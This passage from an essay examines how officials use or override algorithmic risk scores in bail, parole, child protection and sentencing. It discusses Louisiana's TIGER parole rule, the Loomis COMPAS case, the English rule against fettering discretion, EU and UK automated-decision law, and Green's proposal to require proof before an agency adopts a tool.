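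So a recommendation can change decisions even when an official can reject it with almost no effort. This partly supports premise 4, but the judges kept much of their independence. Adding 15 percentage points to 31 percent gives 46 percent, so they still rejected the advice in more than half of the low- and moderate-risk cases. The state had also asked for a big change. Its recommendation covered 90 percent of all cases, and to match what judges were already doing, it would have needed a risk-score cut-off of about 4 points instead of 14.

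Albright measured what the judges decided, not whether they were right, so the study cannot show that the recommendation replaced good judgment. The recommendation might even have freed some judges to act on their own view, such as a judge who thought a defendant should be released but feared the headlines if he then committed a crime. This fear of blame is also a reason to doubt Snow's assumption that officials under loose rules do what they think best.

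The same fear makes a harsh recommendation harder to reject. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist asked about a high-risk pupil, "you're just going to let them go?" Similarly, a child-protection supervisor who drops Leanne's report despite a high score will have to answer for that if Ben is hurt, but hardly anybody will call her to account for an unnecessary visit. One of Snow's practitioners said she would never withdraw a case because of a low score.

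Fear of blame may also explain why the weaker bail judges in Angelova's study became harsher after a case of serious violence, a change that looked like error. Albright points out that such an arrest may draw attention to lenient judges, so that they face worse consequences for their next mistake. If so, some of those judges were protecting themselves, and a recommendation to release might have helped keep them from becoming harsher.

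Other research that Albright cites also fits her account, but less clearly. In a study of American sentencing guidelines, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Errors in either direction still affected the sentences, so the judges did not fully correct them. David Hausman found that release rates in American immigration detention fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from their tool, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

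### Allegheny's "mandatory" reports

Allegheny County requires more than a brief spoken statement from anyone who wants to depart from the score. Under the first version of its tool, staff still dropped 39 percent of the reports marked for mandatory investigation.

Snow takes that figure as a sign that some staff may have been ignoring the tool, and she criticises the county's evaluators for not allowing for this when they measured the tool's effects. The figure could equally mean that staff read the score, listened to what the caller said and disagreed. Either way, the need for approval did not suppress judgment much, since staff broke the rule two times in five and so treated it more like strong advice.

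Having to convince a supervisor before departing from the score seems to have left staff most of their freedom. Thin evidence from the county's software fault suggests that the rule did not make them much better at spotting errors or ensure that they departed from the score in the right cases.

### Louisiana's parole rule

Louisiana uses risk scores to exclude large parts of its prison population from parole automatically. Seven national experts told ProPublica in 2025 that no other state does this.

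The score comes from TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant to work out which prisoners most needed counselling, therapy or job training. Parole officials began using it in 2018. LSU (2021) said the score "guides" decisions about whom to release, and board members used it differently from one another. Some refused to parole anyone rated above low risk. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, paid more attention to a prisoner's disciplinary record and courses, and said of moderate-risk prisoners, "I wasn't going to throw them out."

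A 2024 law ended the Louisiana parole board's freedom to release prisoners with moderate or high risk ratings. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), from August 1 of that year parole required a low-risk rating, 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, completion of any required treatment and courses, and a unanimous board vote. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible.

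ProPublica compared two men with the same risk score and similar records. Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences, went before the parole board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked Allen whether the risk tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck and had not violated his parole.

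Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. In prison he had signed up for drug treatment, trained in a trade and attended anger management classes, and his hearing was due in September 2024. Two months before it, officials wrote that his moderate risk rating had made him ineligible. One factor against him was a parole violation for drinking and staying out after curfew, linked to a 1994 drug conviction.

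TIGER scores are based mostly on a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and previous parole violations. They do not account for efforts to reform in prison. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, Alexander's eyesight and wheelchair may make an old record a poor guide to what he would do next. The board might have refused him parole anyway, but under the new law it could not consider releasing him.

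The rule restricts the parole board's judgment in only one direction. The board can still refuse parole to people with low risk scores, because a low score does not entitle anybody to release. But it can no longer release people with high scores, even though a humane check on the scores would sometimes require it.

One successful parolee, chosen by journalists, does not prove that the board's judgment was better than the score. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that about 23 percent of the people the board released returned to custody over five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. But the board chose people who seemed likely to do well, and it often saw the score when deciding. A fairer test would compare prisoners with moderate ratings whom the board paroled before August 2024 with similar prisoners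 who were released without a board decision.

The rule also took away some prisoners' chance to be heard. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. Coglianese's proposal would let an agency remove discretion from the decision but still require someone to hear the person out, whereas Louisiana removed both the discretion and the hearing. Alexander said that prisoners had "lost hope in being able to do anything to reduce their time".

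Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, defended it as a way to stop hopeless applications from delaying deserving ones. Yet the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023.

The rule was still in force in mid-2026. The board's report, published that June, refers to people who cannot apply for parole "due to their risk assessment score". Many of them will leave prison early anyway, because state law requires their release once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The board now reviews their risks and needs when deciding whether to attach conditions to their supervision, so it exercises judgment about them only after the law has settled their release. In May, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, still described the board's power as largely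 ceded to an algorithm. The Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a campaign group's summary of that year's legislation, lists wider medical release and more time for prisoners to finish required programmes, but no change to the score rule.

Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month once the law took effect. They have since recovered a little, with the board granting parole in 114 of 391 cases in 2025, compared with 71 of 343 in 2024. The score rule is only one cause of the fall, since the same law required every vote to be unanimous. The board also points out that people convicted of violent offences now make up more than 55 percent of prisoners, up from about 43 percent in 2012. The rule will matter less over time, because another law from the same session abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed from August 2024 onwards (Louisiana Legislature,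 *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024).

### Procedure, time and skill

Even rules that don't forbid staff from using their judgment can leave them less time to do so. The Munro Review, which Eileen Munro led for the British government and completed in 2011, described this problem in English child protection. Officials had added more procedure after each scandal, and social workers had to finish an initial assessment of a child within 10 working days and a fuller one within 35. Munro argued that the system had come to reward staff for following the process correctly, whether or not it helped the child, and that filling in forms took time away from families. She recommended abolishing both deadlines and the division between the two assessments.

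The review is good evidence that procedure can become a burden, and that burden limits empathy, because a worker with no time cannot sit and wait for Leanne to explain about her mother. It offers much less evidence about risk scores. A deadline or a long form takes up an afternoon, but following a rule about what to do with a score of 18 takes almost no time. A strict rule on a score might even save time in routine cases.

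Munro also thought that heavy procedure kept social workers from building expertise. Philip Gillingham, who has studied decision tools in Australian child protection, asked in the title of a 2011 article whether they were "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". Snow cites his work among earlier research that found novices more likely to defer to tools, while experts combined them with their own judgment or ignored them. She found no link between experience and how workers used the tools in her own 13 interviews, but these were far too few to reveal one reliably.

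Novices may follow a score because using it has stopped them learning, or because they have not learned yet and sensibly take advice, so even a clear link between inexperience and following scores would be hard to interpret. To show that strict rules erode skill, researchers would have to test the same workers' unaided judgment before and after several years under such rules. The worry is still reasonable, because an agency may not discover that its workers have lost these skills until the software fails.

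### The case for strictness

When people often make a tool's results worse, restricting their overrides can sometimes improve those results. Bail judges vary widely in skill, and most of those in the city Angelova studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The weaker judges fell short of the tool by much more than the better judges beat it, so the better judges would have to hear about 70 percent of the cases before unrestricted overrides reduced misconduct on average. A court might restrict only the weaker judges if it could identify them, but even the researchers could not reliably rank individual judges.

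Loose rules also let officials be more lenient with some groups than others. Dasha Pruss, then at the University of Pittsburgh, describes earlier research on Kentucky, which found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that racial disparities in release grew. In Allegheny, by contrast, the default for high scores narrowed a racial gap in investigations.

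Another danger of leaving a tool optional is that nobody will use it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania criminal judges about an instrument that the state's sentencing commission introduced in July 2020. It adds up points for things like age, gender and earlier convictions to produce a score from 0 to 18. After more than 100 mostly hostile public testimonies, the commission decided not to show judges the score. Instead, judges saw "Additional Information" for low- and high-risk defendants, meaning they should consider ordering a report on the defendant before sentencing, and "NA" for everyone else.

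Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the risk instrument, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. One judge did not believe the instrument was in use and called a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission's analysis found that judges had not changed how often they ordered reports. About half of those Pruss interviewed worried that risk tools ignored a defendant's humanity, and one objected to any formula that "takes away my ability to see the humanity" of defendants. But this instrument had not taken that ability away, because the judges were free to ignore it and did.

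Nearly all the same judges said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines. They could evidently work within some limits on their discretion, so a firmer instruction might have got the instrument noticed. It probably would not have improved their sentences, though. Most had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. In some counties a report takes 60 days or more, so a judge who followed the prompt to order one could have kept a low-risk defendant in jail for two extra months to learn what she could have asked him in court. Pruss attributes the neglect of the instrument mainly to poor publicity, local custom and the removal of information that judges might have wanted, and strict rules would have made judges use the instrument without making it worth using.

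### Rules between advice and compulsion

Agencies can discourage weak overrides of risk scores without banning good ones, usually by asking for written reasons. This works best when the good reasons are facts that a worker can write down. For example, a worker can write that the man whose record produced the score has died, and a supervisor can check it. But the requirement also stops workers from overriding a score when they leave a home visit uneasy and cannot say why, and some of those workers will be right.

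Rules for overriding a recommendation can require too little effort or too much. Kentucky required only two spoken words, so a judge could reject the recommendation out of habit. A two-page form would deter a call screener with 15 cases to get through, perhaps even when she had noticed something important. Requiring effort also doesn't reliably prevent bad overrides, because an official who is confident but wrong will fill in the form without hesitation, while a colleague who has a good point but doubts herself may not.

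It also matters which decisions staff must justify. Allegheny County asks supervisors for reasons when they drop a high-risk report. This is sensible if missing a child in danger is worse than visiting a safe family, but it adds to the fear of blame, which already discourages staff from dropping these reports. The county could offset this by reviewing a random sample of cases in which staff followed the score, so that following it was no longer the safe choice for them.

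Snow's suggestion that staff should rely on a tool less in unusual cases could also become a rule, with a firm default for common cases and free judgment for the rest. English courts would probably prefer this to a ban on exceptions, since they object when public bodies bind themselves too rigidly. But if the worker decides which cases are unusual, she can avoid the default whenever she likes, much as the doctors in Lipsky's veterans' hospitals stretched the exception for tests before admission. A published list of qualifying facts would be harder to stretch. If it included the recent death of someone who looked after the child, a supervisor could set the default aside for Leanne and Ben without having to explain a feeling.

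## Human discretion as a legal safeguard

An English council that told its social workers to follow a risk score without exception would probably be acting unlawfully, however accurate the score was. Courts in common-law countries treat an official's discretion as a duty as well as a power, so if Parliament has given her a choice, she has to make it herself in each case. Settling the choice in advance by adopting a rigid policy is called fettering discretion.

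### The rule against fettering

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The ministry could give firms grants towards new equipment, but it refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had bought a huge number of gas cylinders at about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. Lord Reid said that a ministry with many similar applications could adopt a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

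The rule against fettering therefore allows an agency to set a firm default for high scores if its staff can still hear why a case is different. The rule restrains only the body that holds the discretion, so a legislature can remove that discretion by statute, as Louisiana's did when it made TIGER scores decisive for parole.

Oswald (2018) argues in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* that a public body could break the law if its staff follow a tool unthinkingly. The body may have fettered its discretion if it built the tool itself, or handed its decision to a company that Parliament never chose if it bought the tool.

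Oswald discusses a tool that police in Durham used to help decide which offenders could join a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court. It forecast serious offending using only the local force's records. An officer might know about an offence in a neighbouring area, or have intelligence linking the offender to organised crime. Oswald argues that officers must be free to consider such facts, that their force should expect them to, and that they should record how they did so.

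She also points out that a score often measures something other than what the legal test requires. An English custody officer may hold someone after charge to prevent further offences only if the officer has reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary. A high chance of reoffending is relevant, but it does not show that less restrictive measures would fail.

The law might also push officials towards these tools, because English courts can overturn a decision that ignored something relevant. In 2018 a court said that the Parole Board should have sought more information about the crimes of John Worboys, a convicted rapist. Oswald suggests that courts may one day expect such information to include an algorithmic risk assessment. Officials would then have to consider the score without following it blindly, which is close to Snow's artificing.

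McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, applies similar principles from Canadian law. A computer can run British Columbia's lottery for moose hunters without any loss of discretion because the legislature left none. Where the legislature does expect judgment, McCann thinks an algorithm cannot exercise it, because its designers have fixed in advance how it can respond, so the people using it have to.

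McCann gives the example of an animal charity with legal power to rehome abandoned dogs. A tool reads each application and recommends approving it, rejecting it or looking more closely. An employee checks what the tool has highlighted, looks through the rest for a reason to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. In McCann's view, she has still exercised discretion. That might change if her employer demanded a pace that nobody could keep up without the tool, because she might stop forming her own opinions. An agency can therefore suppress judgment without forbidding it, and this could be happening to Snow's hurried social workers.

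McCann's claim about what algorithms cannot do is weaker now than in 2023, because a current language model can respond to an unusual fact in an application even if its developers never listed that fact. But McCann also argues that a person who makes a decision, unlike software, commits herself to it and to its effects on somebody.

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discussed the subject in two lectures in 2025. In *AI and Public Law*, given to government lawyers that November, Sales (2025) said it may be unlawful for an official with a discretionary power to use an automated system without overseeing it. Such a system might have to be limited to flagging concerns for a person to look into. He thought its use could be lawful if the official had the authority and competence to change the decision, considered all the relevant data, and gave it more than token oversight. The lecture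 does not bind any court, and Sales worded it cautiously, but it gives public bodies a fairly clear idea of what a judge might ask them to prove.

English courts also object to unlimited discretion. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), an earlier lecture given in Singapore, describes a 2020 case about live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. An agency that gave its staff a risk score and told them to use it however they liked could not use the rule against fettering to excuse the lack of guidance.

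### Eric Loomis and his COMPAS scores

The best-known American ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, though the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

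Loomis's COMPAS scores were high for all three kinds of risk. The report containing them said they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe their sentence is. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them for sentencing anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, which he said suggested "you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

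Loomis argued that the judge's use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method the company kept secret, because he had a right to an individualised sentence and the score described a group, and because COMPAS took his sex into account. An expert witness for Loomis said that the court did not know whether the software was comparing him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

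The court rejected all three arguments. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, the court was satisfied that outside studies had checked the tool's accuracy and that Loomis could see his own answers and scores. It also accepted that men reoffend more often on average and thought a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes.

On individualised sentencing, the court said that a score would raise a due process problem if it determined the outcome, but that a judge could consider one alongside other evidence and should feel able to disagree with it. The trial judge had other reasons for ruling out probation, and later said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court upheld the use of the score partly because he was free to disagree with it, although he had agreed with it.

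According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, the court also barred judges from using the score to make a sentence longer or shorter. It required the score to come with warnings that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk.

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the court contradicted itself. There is no reason to use a score that may only confirm the sentence a judge would have passed anyway, and a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. This is a strong objection to the court's reliance on the trial judge's later statement. Nobody could check that statement, and Sales notes that English courts are wary of reasons officials give only after a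 challenge. Kentucky's bail judges also changed their decisions in response to a recommendation they could reject in two words. Green's objection is weaker against the rule itself, because a score can tip a close case without being the only reason for the result.

A judge who wants to disagree with a high score also needs to know why it is high. Loomis's judge listed his history on supervision and his COMPAS result as separate reasons, but COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file, so the same facts may have counted against him twice. The judge could not tell, because the company did not reveal how COMPAS weighted those facts. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that human supervision cannot justify the use of an opaque tool, because nobody can give a prediction its proper weight without knowing the reasons for it.

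### Three statutes and their tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". It allows exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The regulation does not cover criminal investigations, but a separate directive places similar limits on the police.

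The EU's data-protection advisers said in 2018 that a person's involvement counts only if it is meaningful, not "just a token gesture". Sales later adopted their tests of authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's highest court widened the scope of Article 22 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. Under that reasoning, an agency does not necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the score suggests.

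The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Sales explains, the general prohibition now protects only especially sensitive information, such as medical records. With other data, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and organisations must consider how far the decision rested on profiling. No UK court had interpreted the new provisions when Sales spoke in August 2025.

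A child-protection file usually contains health information, so the stricter rule would often still apply to someone like Leanne. If it did not, she might have to ask for a human review after the agency had decided. Green objects that such rights help only people with the knowledge and means to use them, and that a review can come too late to prevent the harm.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (June 2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, so public bodies need to check which date applies to them.

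The AI Act also bans predicting crime, but only when the prediction is based solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality. As with Article 22, the scope of the ban depends on how "solely" is interpreted.

These tests concern what the human reviewer knows, does and has the power to change, so a county could pass them all even if its supervisors make the tool's results worse.

The EU's advisers and the British regulator have also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the tool too routinely. But the rate of agreement is a poor test on its own. If a tool were right in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95 times, and a careless one could look more independent by overruling it at random.

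### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible reasons for a general right to have a human decide, and concludes that none of them justifies one. Humans might decide more accurately than machines. Those affected might deserve to take part and hear reasons. The state might owe each person individual, reasoned consideration. Finally, machine decisions might harm society.

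His examples show why the accuracy argument is difficult. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. But in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. People then chose where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes.

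Huq also observes that humans design and train every such tool, so he thinks the dispute is about when humans are involved. Officials who listen to families before choosing a cut-off score have used human judgment, even if nobody uses it again when a report about Leanne comes in.

Huq would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people it gives a 30 percent risk turn out to have the outcome. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position more broadly as a preference for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

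Such a right could help defendants in New Mexico, where the records were too poor to show whether the PSA worked equally well for different racial groups. To defend the tool in court, the state might have to improve its records. But the right would do little for Denise at sentencing, because her sentence does not depend only on her risk.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every ground offered for it, including accuracy and dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

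### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to correct the algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. Requiring oversight therefore gives false assurance that a flawed tool is safe, and lets those who chose the tool blame the officials overseeing it.

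He is right that governments rely on people in this way. Allegheny County, for example, told the public that its tool would have few if any unintended bad effects because staff were willing to use their discretion. But the 41 documents are not a random sample. Ten concern the AFST and American criminal justice tools, which had already attracted controversy, so their authors had a particular reason to stress human control.

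The evidence about people's performance is more mixed than Green suggests. He cites research showing that automation bias persists after training, and that explanations can make people trust an algorithm even when it is wrong. London police officers judged about three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Angelova's later study of bail judges also supports him. The evidence from child protection supports his argument less. Green mentions the Allegheny screeners who noticed faulty scores, but his article came out before the Colorado trial, in which teams with a score seem to have added useful judgment.

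Green also argues that oversight requires people to check a system that the agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. This would be hopeless if they had only the same information as the system, but some of them know relevant facts that it lacks. Whether oversight works therefore depends heavily on what the overseer can find out.

The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test. In *Loomis*, the court had doubts about COMPAS and answered them partly by pointing to judges' discretion. Nobody knows whether it would have banned the scores or accepted them anyway if it could not have relied on that discretion. Critics are also not always satisfied by a promise of human control. Pennsylvania's judges were going to keep their discretion, yet public hostility still led the sentencing commission to withhold the scores from them.

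Green's best evidence about blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system had put it into use, not the officers. Yet the companies blamed the officers. The chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

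Albright's account of Kentucky suggests that officials who follow a recommendation can use it to deflect blame, but the Detroit officers followed the machine's output and were blamed anyway. Front-line staff may therefore face criticism whichever way they decide. Holding them responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Even then, whoever chose the tool should answer for its defects.

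### Requiring proof before adoption

Green does not want to hand decisions over to algorithms. He proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it for serious decisions. It would ask whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool is for that purpose. He combines the last two questions like this:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
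|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows it helps | People alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows it helps |

If people are to work with the tool, the agency would also need evidence that they do so well. Green suggests testing this first on lay people and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would publish the results and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018. The city council reviews each proposal and discusses it at a public meeting.

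This is a better safeguard than assuming a supervisor will catch whatever goes wrong. It would also have made Louisiana explain why a tool built to match prisoners with counselling and training should be used to decide who could apply for parole.

A laboratory experiment can't show whether a risk score reduces injuries to children. The Colorado researchers could study injuries only because teams used the score on real reports, so an agency would sometimes need permission to run a limited randomised trial before it had the proof that Green's proposal requires. The proposal also places the burden of proof on the new tool. Existing practice may never have been tested in this way, and most of the bail judges in Angelova's study would have struggled to pass such a test.

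### Reasons for discretion other than prediction

The best reply to Green is that correcting predictions is only one reason to give officials discretion. McCann argues that failing to exercise discretion when a decision calls for it is a fault in itself, even if the algorithm is accurate and its error rates are the same for every group. A judge who merely adopted a score when sentencing Denise would not have decided what she deserves.

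Sales makes a related argument about dignity. He argues that using tools that predict from past behaviour means treating people as if they will go on as before, and so failing to recognise them as moral agents who can change. He also values a hearing where another person listens and can empathise, and wants people to remain as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in an unusual case. Coglianese's right to empathy could be met by a listener who has no discretion, whereas Sales's safety valve must be someone with the power to change the outcome.

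Accountability is another reason to keep human discretion. In a case about prison terms, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working". A supervisor who has thought about Leanne's case can explain why she opened an investigation, and a court can examine her reasons. If she only followed the score, she can report it but has no reasons of her own.

Green could accept much of this reply. He thinks individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, and his table leaves such decisions mainly to people. The reply supports discretion over what someone deserves and whether a rule fits the case much more than it supports letting an official replace a tested prediction with her own guess. It also depends on the official using her judgment. The old bail hearings in Harris County, for example, had a human decision-maker but did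 little for individual justice.

The law can make room for both Green's demand for proof and the case for discretion. When the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, it also held that the force had failed to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. However much discretion its officers had, the force had to carry out that check itself, because an officer deciding whether to stop someone could not have done so.
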